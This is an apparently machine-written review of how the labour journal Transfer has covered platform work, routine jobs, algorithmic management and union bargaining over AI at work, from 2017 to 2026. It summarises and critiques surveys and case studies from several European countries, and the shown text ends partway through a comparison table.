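# The journal Transfer on digitalisation, platform work and AI at work

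## The journal and its issues on digital work

*Transfer: European Review of Labour and Research* is a quarterly, peer-reviewed journal on work, trade unions and employment policy in Europe. It first appeared in 1995. The commercial academic publisher SAGE took over publication in 2010 and produces the journal for the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) in Brussels, the research and training centre of the European Trade Union Confederation, which represents national unions at EU level. Research articles appear in English, and editors usually print their introductions in French and German as well.

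The journal was late to take up digital technology as a theme. An old ETUI-REHS page, *Transfer. The European Review of Labour and Research*, lists the themes of the twelve issues from 2003 to 2005. They include immigration, corporate social responsibility and union renewal, but none is about technology.

Jane Parker is Co-Editor-in-Chief of Transfer, according to ETUI's *Managing Editor Journal Transfer (Part-time)*, a vacancy notice that closed in January 2026. Parker is a senior researcher at the institute and an adjunct professor at Massey University in NewZealand, according to Social Europe's author profile, *Jane Parker*. The other co-editor is probably Philippe Pochet, who signed the editorial of the first 2026 issue with Parker. Pochet was the institute's general director until June 2023, according to *Philippe Pochet*, a biography from the Bulgarian union confederation KNSB. Some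 reference works still list an earlier editor, Maria Jepsen.

### What the union link means for a reader

The ETUI notice describes the journal's purpose as dialogue between the European trade union movement and researchers, and its contributors come from both groups. Jepsen and Jan Drahokoupil, who edited the two 2017 issues on the digital economy, were both ETUI researchers. Drahokoupil also wrote a research article in the second issue with an ETUI colleague, Agnieszka Piasna. Union officials mostly contribute pieces of three or four pages, while research articles run to fifteen or twenty. External reviewers read submissions, and the managing editor passes their comments to the authors.

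None of this makes the research articles unreliable, but it may narrow the choice of questions. The titles of all eight research articles in the 2023 special issue on AI mention unions, bargaining, negotiation or worker voice, and none mentions productivity or the employer's case for the software. Readers will find a good deal here on what unions have done about AI, but will need other sources on whether the software makes a warehouse run better. The short pieces by officials are best read as statements of what a union wanted in a given year.

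### The terms

Platform work is paid work that people find and do through an app or website. Some of it is done in person, such as delivering food, driving passengers or caring for children. The rest is done online, so a client in one country can buy a logo or a batch of labelled images from a worker in another. Writers in the journal often call online work crowdwork when a client offers small tasks to many people at once.

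Algorithmic management means the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. The software can be a trained model or a fixed rule, such as one that cuts a courier's access to shifts after three late deliveries. Call centres and warehouses with ordinary employees use it as well as platforms, so the subject only partly overlaps with platform work. Between 2017 and 2023, the journal's focus moved from platform work towards algorithmic management.

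Three more terms come from European labour relations. Collective bargaining is negotiation between unions and employers that ends in an agreement binding on both. A firm's employees elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and consultation and, in some countries, a share in decisions. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before installing technology that can monitor staff. "Social partners" is the European term for unions and employers' associations together. These arrangements developed for employees, but most platforms treat their workers as self-employed, which is why many of the articles focus on workers' legal status.

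### The two issues of 2017

Drahokoupil and Jepsen's two numbered introductions share the title *The digital economy and its implications for labour*. The first, in issue 23(2), is subtitled "The platform economy". The second, in 23(3), is about how digitalisation, the spread of digital technology through production, services and the organisation of work, affects the labour market. The two introductions separate questions that public debate at the time often treated as one. The first question is how people are hired, and what happens to wages and rights when an app connects workers with customers. The second is how jobs themselves change, including those of people who have never used a platform, as machines take over some tasks and some people gain while others lose. These questions need separate answers because a country could have very few couriers working through apps and still see its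 clerical jobs change a great deal.

The editors chose a wide range of subjects, as the *Transfer* listing on EconPapers, a sister index to IDEAS, shows. The first issue has six research articles. Mark Graham, Isis Hjorth and Vili Lehdonvirta report on online platform workers in poorer countries. Brian Fabo, Jovana Karanovic and Katerina Dukova look for an adequate European policy on platforms, while Alex Pazaitis, Vasilis Kostakis and Michel Bauwens study the Enspiral Network, a cooperative venture that they present as another way to organise digital work. Two articles are about law. Adrián Todolí-Signes asks whether gig workers need their own employment regime, and Annamaria Donini and three Italian colleagues consider collective protections for crowdworkers.

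The remaining article, which opens the issue, is *Digitalisation, between disruption and evolution*, by Gérard Valenduc and Patricia Vendramin. It comes closest to giving the two issues a common theory. Valenduc and Vendramin compare the digital economy with several decades of earlier computerisation and ask which parts of it are new. They find that the main change is in how digital businesses make money. Digitised information has become a resource that firms collect and exploit much as they once did raw materials. Serving one more user costs a digital firm next to nothing. A platform also sells to two groups at once, and each group attracts the other. More couriers attract more restaurants and diners, whose orders attract more couriers, so a firm that gets ahead in such a market tends to stay ahead.

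They see more continuity in the forms of work. Telework had already made jobs less tied to a workplace, and mobile devices took this further. Firms were contracting out tasks, calling in staff at short notice and replacing employees with freelancers well before delivery apps existed. Crowdwork combines the very old practice of paying by the piece with a new worldwide online market for piecework.

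If platform work mostly extends casual and outsourced work, the law and bargaining practice developed for such work can be adapted to cover it, and governments waste time by waiting for an entirely new body of law. But if the business model is new, that adaptation may fail because the firm that sets the price and ranks the worker claims to be only an intermediary. The article supports both points, but it is a conceptual synthesis, so it cannot show how many workers are in each situation or how fast that is changing.

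The second issue, 23(3), has five research articles. Roma Keister and Piotr Lewandowski examine the rise of routine work in Central and Eastern Europe, which contradicts the expectation that computers would remove routine jobs everywhere. Piasna and Drahokoupil write about gender inequalities, and Anna Ilsøe compares how the social partners in Denmark, Sweden and Germany responded to digitalisation in services. The other two articles are more speculative. Philipp Staab discusses the "consumption dilemma" of digital capitalism, and Ville-Veikko Pulkka asks whether a basic income could stabilise a digital economy.

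Both issues close with shorter contributions, and those in the first come from people with a direct stake. *Janus and the trade union challenge of digital technology* is by Thiébaut Weber, then a confederal secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation. The two-faced Roman god suits a movement that could neither reject the technology nor welcome it without conditions. In *Slave to the keyboard*, Kristy Milland, a Canadian who had worked for years on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, wrote about the broken promises of the gig economy. *Decent crowdwork*, by Aileen Körfer and Oliver Röthig of the service-sector union federation UNI Europa, presents the matter as a fight for labour law. The three together fill ten pages. Milland's is especially valuable because it is the only one written from inside the work, but it is the account of one unusually articulate worker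 and is limited evidence of what is typical.

The short pieces in the second issue cover specific attempts at a remedy. Fredrik Söderqvist sets out a Nordic approach to regulating labour platforms, and Arianna Tassinari and Vincenzo Maccarrone describe the mobilisation of couriers in Italy. Sandrino Graceffa and Sarah de Heusch write about reinventing work from the standpoint of SMart, a Belgian cooperative that employs freelancers so that they get the social protection of employees.

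### From platforms to AI

The journal published no further special issue on digital work for more than five years, but articles on the subject continued to appear. IDEAS lists two relevant items in the 2019 volume. Anna Spånt Enbuske contributed a short piece on digitalisation, the work environment and personal integrity, and Todolí-Signes wrote on automated decisions and discrimination in the first article since 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in its title. The journal covered SMart again in 2020, in a case study by Julien Charles, Isabelle Ferreras and Auriane Lamine. IDEAS also lists two articles from 2021, one by Ilsøe, Trine Larsen and Emma Bach on people who combine platform work with other jobs, and one by Todolí-Signes on the health risks of work managed by AI. In 2022 Ricardo Buendia Esteban assessed EU initiatives on platform workers' rights.

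Issue 29(1), *Regulating AI at work*, appeared in February 2023. Its guest editors were Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer, and Virginia Doellgast, who studies employment relations. In their introduction, they argue that legal protections held by individuals work poorly where workers have no collective voice.

European data protection law lets workers ask what data their employer holds on them, and limits some decisions made by software alone. Suppose a call-centre agent uses these rights to get her file. She learns her own score but not how the system scores everyone else, so she cannot tell whether it marks down people with an accent or those who take longer with difficult callers. She may also hesitate to complain, since the employer decides whether to renew her contract. A union or works council can compare many such files, pay for an expert, and sometimes bargain over the system before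 the firm buys it.

The eight research articles in EconPapers' *Transfer* listing for those years fall into two groups of four. The first group deals with rules and with the programmes of governments and unions. De Stefano and Simon Taes write on algorithmic management and collective bargaining, and Philippa Collins and Joe Atkinson on worker voice in Britain after Brexit. Martin Krzywdzinski, Detlef Gerst and Florian Butollo examine the strategies of German unions, and Anke Hassel and Didem Özkiziltan discuss what the German government and unions should do about the risks of AI at work. The second group compares bargaining across countries. Oscar Molina and ten colleagues compare collective bargaining over AI. Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady study digitalised services in Germany and Norway. Valeria Pulignano, Marco Hauptmeier and Dorien Frans study the car industry in Germany and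 Belgium, and Julie Garneau, Sara Pérez-Lauzon and Christian Lévesque study aerospace plants in Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

Germany appears in four of the eight titles, and most of the other countries named also have fairly strong unions. These cases are useful for studying what collective voice can achieve, but they give weaker support to the claim that voice is what workers elsewhere lack, because few of them show what individual rights do on their own in a workplace with no union. Many platform workers are in that position, and for them the thesis is more useful as a description of the problem than as a remedy.

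After this issue, AI rarely appeared in the journal's article titles. The last three issues of 2023, the first two of 2024, all four of 2025 and the first two of 2026 contain about sixty research articles, only one of which has AI in its title. That fifteen-page article, by Özkiziltan and Fabio Landini in 31(4), is about the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that classes many uses of AI in hiring and managing workers as high-risk. Toon Van Overbeke's study of industrial action and automation, which EconPapers lists in 32(1), is on a related subject but focuses on robots.

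Platform work received more attention, with six articles in the same period. Two appeared in 29(3), one by Pulignano and colleagues on domestic care platforms and one by Sarah Abdelnour, Émilien Julliard and Dominique Méda on how French inspectors and social security agencies promote employee status. Issue 29(4) had three, by Ana Diakonidze on Georgia, by James Duggan, Michelle O'Sullivan and Maeve O'Sullivan on three liberal market economies, and by Kristin Jesnes on food delivery in Norway. Anja Eleveld and Erik Wesselius published one on hospitality in 2026. Climate policy has taken up much of the remaining space. All of issue 32(2), the latest in the listing as of December 1, 2026, is about unions and climate change, and its introduction, *Workers as climate actors* (2026), went online in July. The lack of articles on AI since the journal devoted a whole issue to AI at work is surprising,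 given that the issue came out just as ChatGPT was reaching the public.

The table gives the main articles, with the kind of evidence on which each chiefly relies.

| Year | Article | Evidence | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Valenduc and Vendramin | Conceptual argument | Old and new in digitalisation |
| 2017 | Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta | Survey and interviews | Online platform work in poorer countries |
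| 2017 | Keister and Lewandowski | Statistics | Routine jobs in Central and Eastern Europe |
| 2017 | Piasna and Drahokoupil | Statistics | Gender inequalities |
| 2017 | Ilsøe | Case studies | Social partners and digital services |
| 2017 | Todolí-Signes | Legal argument | Status of gig workers |
| 2017 | Donini and colleagues | Legal argument | Collective protection of crowdworkers |
| 2019 | Todolí-Signes | Legal argument | Automated decisions and discrimination |
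| 2021 | Ilsøe, Larsen and Bach | Survey | Platform work beside other jobs |
| 2021 | Todolí-Signes | Legal argument | Health risks of management by AI |
| 2023 | De Stefano and Taes | Legal argument | Bargaining over algorithmic management |
| 2023 | Collins and Atkinson | Legal argument | Worker voice in Britain |
| 2023 | Krzywdzinski, Gerst and Butollo | Case study | German unions and AI |
| 2023 | Molina and colleagues | Case studies | Bargaining over AI in several countries |
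| 2023 | Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady | Case studies | Limits on algorithmic management |
| 2023 | Jesnes | Case study | Food delivery in Norway |
| 2025 | Özkiziltan and Landini | Legal argument | The AI Act at work |
| 2026 | Van Overbeke | Statistics | Automation and industrial action |
| 2026 | Eleveld and Wesselius | Case study | Platform workers in hospitality |

Other researchers have cited these articles very unevenly. CitEc counts citations for the same family of indexes, and in its figures up to 2025 the article by Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta has 62, more than any other in the journal's history. Among the digital articles, Piasna and Drahokoupil follow with 13 and Ilsøe, Larsen and Bach with 12. Valenduc and Vendramin have 10, as do Fabo, Karanovic and Dukova, and Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady reached the same number in far less time. De Stefano and Taes have 7. Articles the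 journal published in 2017 have drawn 136 citations, by far the most for any year, and nearly half of those are to the article by Graham and colleagues. The index covers mainly economics and misses much of what lawyers and sociologists write, so all the counts are low, and those for the legal articles probably understate actual use the most.

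## Surveys and statistics on platform work, routine jobs and automation

### Online workers in Africa and South-east Asia

The journal's most-cited article, *Digital labour and development* (Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta 2017), challenged the assumption that a worker's location stops mattering once the work is online. Governments relied on this assumption when they promoted online work in the hope of making up for missing local jobs. Malaysia's government wanted 340,000 people from the poorer 40 per cent of earners to work this way by 2020, and Nigeria's ran workshops that introduced thousands of people to the main platforms.

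The evidence comes from platform records and interviews rather than a questionnaire survey. One of the largest platforms gave the researchers anonymised records of all 61,447 projects that its workers completed in March 2013, including the price and the countries of client and worker. Between September 2014 and October 2015, the researchers also interviewed 125 workers and 27 policy-makers, platform owners and people from non-profit organisations in seven cities, including Manila and Lagos. They chose a varied group of workers, most of whom did low-skilled tasks.

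In the records, buyers were concentrated in high-income countries. The only exceptions among the twenty countries that bought the most work were Malaysia (15th) and India (19th). Workers in India and the Philippines did much of the work, but they competed with people in many other places, including the United States and Britain. When the article appeared, the platform had nine million registered workers and four million registered clients, though not all were active. Because workers have so many rivals, they mostly have to accept the price offered.

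Kim-Ly, for example, left a bank in Ho Chi Minh City for data entry at US$8 an hour, which brought in four times her old salary. The client cut the rate to $6 and later closed the contract without warning. She then accepted $4 from another client, and after a year there she did not feel entitled to ask for more. Her bargaining power was very weak, but she was probably still better off than at the bank, since $4 an hour would bring in about twice her old salary if her hours stayed the same.

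The evidence on discrimination is also mixed. Migrants in Malaysia and South Africa who could not legally take local jobs found work online, as did a South African woman who had searched for four years after losing her job at 42. But one client told South Asians not to apply in a job advertisement, and a writer in Nairobi, who expected no work otherwise, let clients believe he lived in Australia.

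The most surprising finding is that platforms, which connect clients and workers directly, can also create new intermediaries. Some workers gained from dealing with clients directly. A Vietnamese software developer who had earned at most $25,000 a year as an employee made $40,000 in 2014 from his own clients. Elsewhere, freelancers with high ratings won more jobs than they could do and passed work on to others. Dalale, a student in Kuala Lumpur, offered to do a writing task for $15 and lost it to a freelancer who asked for $23. That freelancer then offered her the same task for $3.50, and would have kept about 85 per cent of the price before the platform's commission. Each resold job also adds to the reseller's record, so the reseller's advantage grows. Graham and colleagues accept that some resellers earn their share by checking quality or dividing up large tasks.

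There is less evidence on advancement, and the authors write that a full analysis remained to be done. One Kenyan worker learned enough about currency trading from a client to consider trading for himself. Many others knew almost nothing about the client's business or the purpose of their work, which makes it hard to move on to better-paid tasks.

The main limitation is that the 125 people were chosen for variety, so the sample cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers also recruited through the platforms, so they probably missed many people who had tried online work and given up. The records are stronger evidence, although they cover only one platform in one month. They also support the article's most practical proposal, that the few countries with most of the buyers could set minimum terms that clients must meet wherever the workers live.

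### Routine work in Central and Eastern Europe

Research on the United States and Germany had found that routine work declines as computers spread. In *A routine transition in the digital era?*, Keister and Lewandowski (2017) found that one kind of routine work had grown in most of the ten Central and Eastern European countries they studied.

Their measure starts from O*NET, a US database that describes the skills and activities involved in about 1,000 occupations. From these descriptions they score each occupation on five kinds of task: non-routine analytical, non-routine personal, routine cognitive, routine manual and non-routine manual. A task is routine if it consists of explicit, repeatable steps that a programmer could write down. A bank teller does a lot of routine cognitive work, and an assembler does a lot of routine manual work. The researchers then attach the scores to workers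 in the EU Labour Force Survey, using data for 1998 to 2013, and take the average:

R = Σ (share of workers in occupation o × routine score of occupation o)

R can rise because more people enter routine occupations or because occupations become more routine. Hardy, Keister and Lewandowski (2016) used the 2003 and 2014 editions of O*NET in *Technology or Upskilling* to capture the second kind of change.

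In a working version of the article, Keister and Lewandowski (2016) split the change in each country into five parts. The table gives their results on routine cognitive work in five countries from 1998–2000 to 2011–2013. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of change | Romania | Latvia | Poland | Hungary | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers moving between sectors | 18 | 5 | 8 | 0 | −4 |
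| Rising education | −4 | −4 | −10 | −4 | −8 |
| Shifts between occupations | 2 | 11 | 8 | −6 | −8 |
| Change within occupations | −2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Interaction of these | 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 12 | 7 | −5 | −14 |

Romania had the largest rise in routine work, and nearly all of it came from people leaving agriculture for other sectors. Keister and Lewandowski treat the two occupational rows as rough measures of technology's effect, and in Romania these cancel out. In Latvia and Poland, people with the same education in the same sector did move into more routine occupations. Part of the growth in routine work in the region therefore comes from a late move out of farming, and that part provides little evidence of how computers affect clerical jobs once a country has such jobs.

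Men with mid-level skills in manufacturing and women with mid-level skills in services depended most on routine cognitive tasks. Together they made up 33 per cent of the region's workers. Their employment and wages had held up well, but the authors warned that this could later make them expensive and so a target for automation. Routine cognitive work was most common in the middle of the wage distribution, so the authors expected a fall in demand for it to increase inequality.

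The main weakness of Keister and Lewandowski's method is that it relies on American job descriptions. They have to assume that a clerk in Bucharest does the same work as a clerk in Ohio, and they cannot detect changes within an occupation that happened only in Romania. Their categories are also dated. They classed the work of engineers and IT specialists as work that computers assist, which was reasonable for data ending in 2013 but is much less reasonable now that AI systems write software.

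### Gender and second jobs

Since one of those two groups is male and the other female, automation could affect men and women at different times and in different sectors. Piasna and Drahokoupil (2017), in *Gender inequalities in the new world of work*, asked more broadly whether digitalisation was changing the position of women. They looked at the mix of occupations and tasks, and at forms of work such as flexible contracts and platform jobs. They concluded that the old inequalities kept returning despite large changes in the labour market. They also concluded that labour protection should cover new forms of work so that women and men have equal access to good jobs.

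This broad survey of trends does not isolate the effect of any one technology. Women might do worse in digital work because of the technology, or because they entered digital work from lower-paid occupations and with more care work at home. In a later presentation, *Gender digitalization and the gig economy* (2017), Piasna described the aim modestly as laying the ground for a discussion.

Individual data are more useful for studying people with several jobs, the subject of *Multiple jobholding in the digital platform economy* (Ilsøe, Larsen and Bach, 2021). Many people who earn money through platforms also have ordinary jobs, and the same platform income can be an extra for one person and a necessity for another. According to a 2021 notice from FAOS, their research centre at the University of Copenhagen, the study combined administrative registers with two representative surveys of a random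 sample of 18,000 people, from 2017 and 2019. Registers help because few people can say accurately what they earned from several sources in a year.

The paper's phrase "signs of segmentation" suggests that platforms carry over divisions from the ordinary labour market. The caution in "signs" is sensible, because platform work is rare enough that even a large random sample contains few people who do it. If one person in a hundred had done so, a sample of 18,000 would include only 180 of them, and splitting them by platform type and income level would leave very small groups. Denmark also has well-paid ordinary jobs and good registers, so the results may not apply to countries where platform work is the main income.

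*Platform Work in Finland*, a later study that also links a survey to registers, broadly supports these findings. Immigrant background was the strongest predictor of platform work. Low income was associated with online work in particular, and living in a city with in-person work.

### Strikes and robots

Some researchers argue that employers bring in machines to weaken workers who can stop production, while others find that automation does best where employers and workers cooperate. In *The robots strike back?* (2026), Toon Van Overbeke proposes that the effect of strikes on automation depends on a country's labour relations, and tests this with data on 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017. The study covers only robotisation, not scheduling software or AI.

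Van Overbeke finds no conclusive evidence that strikes in themselves predict robotisation. More strikes are associated with more automation in countries with liberal labour relations, where law and collective agreements constrain employers less, but with slower automation in more regulated and cooperative countries.

A simple equation shows how both results can hold at once:

robots = a + b × strikes + c × institutions + d × (strikes × institutions)

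Suppose "institutions" is a score that is high where labour relations are cooperative. One more unit of strikes changes robotisation by b + d × institutions. If b is positive and d is negative, strikes raise robotisation where the score is low and reduce it where the score is high. These effects can cancel out when averaged over all the countries, so strikes may matter even though there is no clear overall effect.

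*Conflict or cooperation?*, Van Overbeke's earlier study of 25 OECD countries between 1993 and 2017, nonetheless found that cooperative countries have more robots. Their cooperative institutions include works councils, as Van Overbeke explained on an LSE blog. A plausible explanation for both results is that employers in these countries install robots with their workers' agreement, and a strike signals that the agreement has broken down, while a strike where employers decide alone gives them a reason to depend less on their staff.

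The design does not establish that strikes affect automation. Workers may strike because they expect robots, and unions often hear of an investment before the machines arrive, so even a strike that comes first may be a response to automation. The effect of institutions is also hard to isolate, because they change slowly and countries that differ in them also differ in much else, including the size of their car industries, which use many robots. Britain and Ireland are the usual European examples of liberal labour relations, so the result for liberal settings probably rests on very few countries. Van Overbeke writes that strikes "correlate" with automation in liberal settings but "slow" it in cooperative ones, though the evidence shows only a correlation in both.

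The evidence would be stronger if the same pattern followed strikes unrelated to technology, such as strikes over a national pension reform. Unlike country averages, case studies of union influence over technology in single firms can also show who decided what and when.

### Newer surveys of algorithmic management

The problem with general surveys of workers is that their questions date quickly. Yvonne Lott, Clare Kelliher and Heejung Chung made this criticism in the journal in 2022, in *Reflecting the changing world of work?*, and proposed new measures. For example, a survey may ask whether someone works from home. An employee who chooses her own hours at home can answer yes, and so can one whose employer has closed the office and logs her keystrokes. A researcher who compares their wellbeing with that of office staff will average two very different situations and may conclude that working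 from home makes no difference.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since collected better data on one such practice, algorithmic management. Its AIM-WORK survey of 2024–2025 covers the working population of all 27 member states and asks about several forms of the practice. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used it to relate these forms to working conditions. Overall, workers under algorithmic management have less autonomy, less chance to take breaks and more stress. The links are strongest where software directs how people do a task and how fast, and exposure to several forms at once tends to make conditions worse. These findings support the journal's shift of attention from platforms to ordinary workplaces. General claims about algorithmic management still need qualifying, because the size and even the direction of the link vary with the form.

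Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that digital monitoring and algorithmic management are associated with lower autonomy and more intense work almost only in Central and Eastern member states. In Western member states, the results for job quality are generally neutral. They take this as a sign that labour market institutions prevent the harm, which agrees with the emphasis on collective voice in the journal's 2023 issue and with Van Overbeke's view that institutions determine what a technology does.

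But Keister and Lewandowski's results suggest another explanation, which is the region's mix of jobs. Most of the Central and Eastern European countries they studied had been adding routine cognitive work, and in the AIM-WORK data, workers in routine manual jobs are more likely to be monitored than those in intellectual ones. If the region has more of the jobs that firms manage most closely by software, some of the contrast would appear even with identical institutions. Comparing people in the same occupation would help, although an assembler in a Romanian supplier plant and one in a German car factory may still do different work. A better test would follow workplaces in one country before and after they gained a works council or a collective agreement. AIM-WORK cannot do this because it has covered only one period so far.

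For online platform work, the closest comparison with Graham and colleagues is a survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, and the European Labour Authority. It drew almost 4,000 responses in 15 member states. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), 78 per cent of respondents report software that tracks their time, 67 per cent report monitoring of their communications and 53 per cent report screenshots or logging of keystrokes. Some 43 per cent face close surveillance combined with rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. Only 14 per cent work under light control, in conditions close to traditional freelancing.

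More than 70 per cent of respondents work under points or rating systems, which supports what Graham and colleagues wrote about the power of ratings. More than half of the software developers are in the most tightly controlled group and only 10 per cent are in the least controlled one, so skill does not always bring independence. The Vietnamese developer who prospered with his own clients may therefore be unusual, although close monitoring does not rule out good pay. Men and women report similar levels of surveillance, so if Piasna and Drahokoupil are right that inequality between them persists, its sources in online work are more likely to be pay, hours or the kind of task. Surveillance varies more with age, with 57 per cent of workers under 35 reporting screen monitoring, against 38 per cent of those aged 50 to 65. Eurofound suggests that older workers use their experience and reputation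 to choose less controlling platforms.

Eurofound does not explain in the article how it found its respondents, and no country has a full list of online platform workers from which to draw a random sample. People who work long hours on the large platforms are easier to reach and may also be the most closely monitored, which would make the percentages too high. Researchers can avoid this problem by using platforms' own records. Haldrup, Ilsøe and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentation of Working Time in the Gig Economy*, studied all 17,641 couriers who worked for the delivery platform Wolt in Denmark over six years. Researchers can do the same for online work only if the platforms agree to share their data, as one did with Graham and colleagues for a single month in 2013.

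## Case studies of platform workers and union bargaining over AI

A survey can show that closely monitored workers have less autonomy, but researchers need case studies to learn how a union persuaded an employer to change the software. They study one or a few companies, interview people on both sides, and read the agreements and other documents. In a comparative case study, they choose cases that are alike in most ways but differ in one that matters. For example, if two call centres use the same software and only one has a works council, closer monitoring in the other may be due to the lack of a council. The reasoning resembles that of an experiment, but the researcher has only two or three cases and cannot assign works councils at random, so some other difference may be the cause.

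### Couriers in Italy and Norway

In October 2016, about fifty couriers for Foodora, a German food-delivery company, went on strike in Turin. This was the first known case of workers organising themselves in Italy's gig economy, according to Jacobin's *Striking the Startups* (2017). Foodora used an app to send cyclists to collect and deliver restaurant meals, and paid them per delivery. The couriers wanted part-time contracts with at least 20 hours of work, and €7.50 an hour plus €1 for each delivery. They also wanted a formal way to communicate with the company, which dealt with them through the app and a WhatsApp group.

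In the five-page article *The mobilisation of gig economy couriers in Italy*, Tassinari and Maccarrone (2017) drew lessons for unions from the strike. In *Riders on the Storm* (2019), they compared couriers in Italy and the UK. They point out that solidarity seems unlikely among people who work alone and under constant monitoring. Even one strike is evidence against that expectation, though it does not show how often couriers organise. Organising did not bring the Turin couriers the status they wanted. In *Le mobilitazioni dei fattorini della gig economy in Italia* (2018), Tassinari and Maccarrone reported that a labour court in the city ruled in April 2018 that the couriers were not employees.

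Foodora hired its Norwegian couriers on part-time contracts when it entered the country in 2015, giving them the employee status that the Turin couriers lacked. *Shifting gears* (Jesnes 2023) examines how the couriers used this advantage and how the company later reduced it. The evidence comes from a longer project, described in *Power relations in app-based food delivery in Norway* (Jesnes 2025). Between 2018 and 2022, Jesnes interviewed 24 couriers, most of them at Foodora and the rest at its rival Wolt. The project also included interviews with five union officials, four platform managers and two representatives of employers' organisations.

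Jesnes chose Foodora Norway as a "critical case" because Norway has strong unions and a long practice of cooperation over new technology. Jesnes reasons that if platforms do not fit into labour relations there, they will not fit anywhere. This inference is probably too strong because, as Jesnes acknowledges, Sweden's transport union negotiated an agreement with Foodora in 2021, and Norwegian unions are fairly weak in private services, where the couriers work.

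Because Foodora's couriers in Norway were employees, they could use the Working Environment Act to get more guaranteed hours. This success encouraged others to join Fellesforbundet, the largest union in the country's private sector. The union's strike fund supported the couriers through a five-week strike in 2019. The strike won much sympathy from consumers and politicians, and Foodora signed a collective agreement.

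The couriers also influenced the software. Foodora's system scored their performance, and when it began to count speed, the risks to their health and safety grew. The Labour Inspectorate had made sure that Foodora had safety representatives, and these representatives and the union pressured the company into changing what went into the score. The inspectorate had no mandate at the time to inspect companies such as Wolt, which used only self-employed couriers.

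Competition from Wolt then weakened the Foodora couriers' position. As Wolt expanded and the pandemic changed the market, Foodora began to use self-employed couriers alongside its employees and gave couriers financial reasons to choose self-employment. Self-employed couriers could also work very long hours at weekends, when demand and earnings are highest, while the law limits such hours for employees. The two groups competed for deliveries and had different interests. Foodora could use more couriers outside its agreement without breaking it. Jesnes concludes that the couriers will find it hard to keep what they won unless other delivery companies sign agreements too.

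The order of events supports this explanation, and Jesnes heard from managers as well as couriers. But the union helped recruit the couriers, first for group discussions and later through its Slack channel, so couriers with some connection to it may be overrepresented. Jesnes tried to correct for this by looking for self-employed couriers and for migrants from outside Europe.

López, Jesnes and colleagues (2024), in *Building labour power in the platform economy*, found a similar pattern of gains and countermoves when they compared Norway with Germany. The German evidence includes interviews with 35 couriers and three managers in 2021 and 2022. Couriers at the grocery company Gorillas tried to set up works councils, and Gorillas later left the country, as Deliveroo had done. Jesnes suggests that leaving can be a response to organising, although both companies may have had commercial reasons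 as well. Jesnes began the research thinking that platforms could fit into the Norwegian model and ended it less sure, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *10 years of platform work in Norway. What now?*

### Self-employed workers beside employees

In Dutch restaurants and hotels, too, self-employed platform workers work alongside employees. *Fragmented solidarity* (Eleveld and Wesselius, 2026), a qualitative study of how solidarity forms between the two groups, describes it as fragmented. This may be because a waiter who takes single shifts through an app can avoid a bad employer by not coming back, while a permanent colleague has more reason to press for better conditions. The colleague may also think that app workers make it easier for the employer to refuse. *Self-employed in the hospitality sector* (Wesselius and Eleveld, 2025), a report on platform workers in the urban west of the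 Netherlands, places them "between flexibility and vulnerability". A union that wants to represent both groups therefore has to ask for protection without appearing to threaten the flexibility that some workers value.

Four other studies, all from 2023, cover different kinds of platform work or different institutions. Pulignano and colleagues studied domestic care platforms, whose workers are in private homes and may never meet a colleague. The French study by Abdelnour, Julliard and Méda focuses on public officials rather than unions. Diakonidze studied Georgia, which is outside the EU. Duggan, O'Sullivan and O'Sullivan compared three liberal market economies.

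### Monitoring software in call centres

In established firms, most workers are employees and many already have representatives, so researchers can study how those representatives use their rights. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway.

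Union and works council representatives dealt with remote monitoring and workforce management software. Remote monitoring lets managers follow an agent's work, for example by listening to calls or timing the gaps between them. Workforce management software typically predicts how many calls will arrive and schedules shifts and breaks to match. Monitoring threatens agents' privacy, and automated scheduling can leave them less discretion over how they work. Representatives in both countries used their rights to protect agents' privacy and discretion.

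Worker representatives in Germany and Norway relied on different sources of power. In Germany, the main one was co-determination, the works council's right to share in decisions such as the choice of monitoring software. In Norway, unions are the main channel of representation and have established ways of cooperating with management. Doellgast and colleagues also point to the enforcement of data protection law.

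The comparison therefore explains how two countries reached a similar result by different routes. Since the companies were alike, a German-style works council does not seem necessary for that result. Doellgast made much the same point in a news article by Greco (2023), calling legal rights crucial but adding that countries can get there in different ways. The two cases cannot show what happens without such rights, because workers had them in both.

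German bargaining over AI has gone especially far at Deutsche Telekom, where management and the group works council have signed several agreements on digital technology since 2016, according to Haipeter et al. (2024). The two sides developed a manifesto on AI, a digital roadmap and what Haipeter et al. call "agile" company agreements on IT. Agile agreements make sense for software because an update can change what a system does long after the works council approved it. But Deutsche Telekom is very large and has an experienced works council, so its agreements are a poor guide to what a small firm can negotiate.

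In *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) report on 34 interviews with telecommunications call-centre workers in the UK and Greece. These workers had serious concerns about new technologies but also tended to "see through" them, and Dencik and colleagues argue against putting technology at the centre of the analysis. They studied how workers experience the software rather than how unions negotiate over it, so their results are not directly comparable with those from Germany and Norway. Still, if workers' main grievances are about pay or pressure from managers, limits on monitoring will solve only part of the problem.

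### Rules on AI in four countries

*It takes two to code* (Molina, Butollo and colleagues, 2023) compares Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain, using laws, collective agreements, policy papers and earlier research rather than interviews. The software it discusses ranges from AI in hiring and banking to apps that track couriers.

Protective standards guarantee the same minimum to large groups of workers, through a law or an agreement that covers many employers, while participatory standards give workers or their representatives a say inside the company. Unions mostly used whichever kind was already strong in their country.

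| Country | What workers or their representatives can use | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Works councils can call in an expert to assess AI | Dispute over the tracking of delivery couriers |
| Denmark | Joint committees discuss new technology | No law requires companies to disclose how an algorithm works |
| Spain | Some agreements give rights over automated decisions | Rights differ between sectors and companies |
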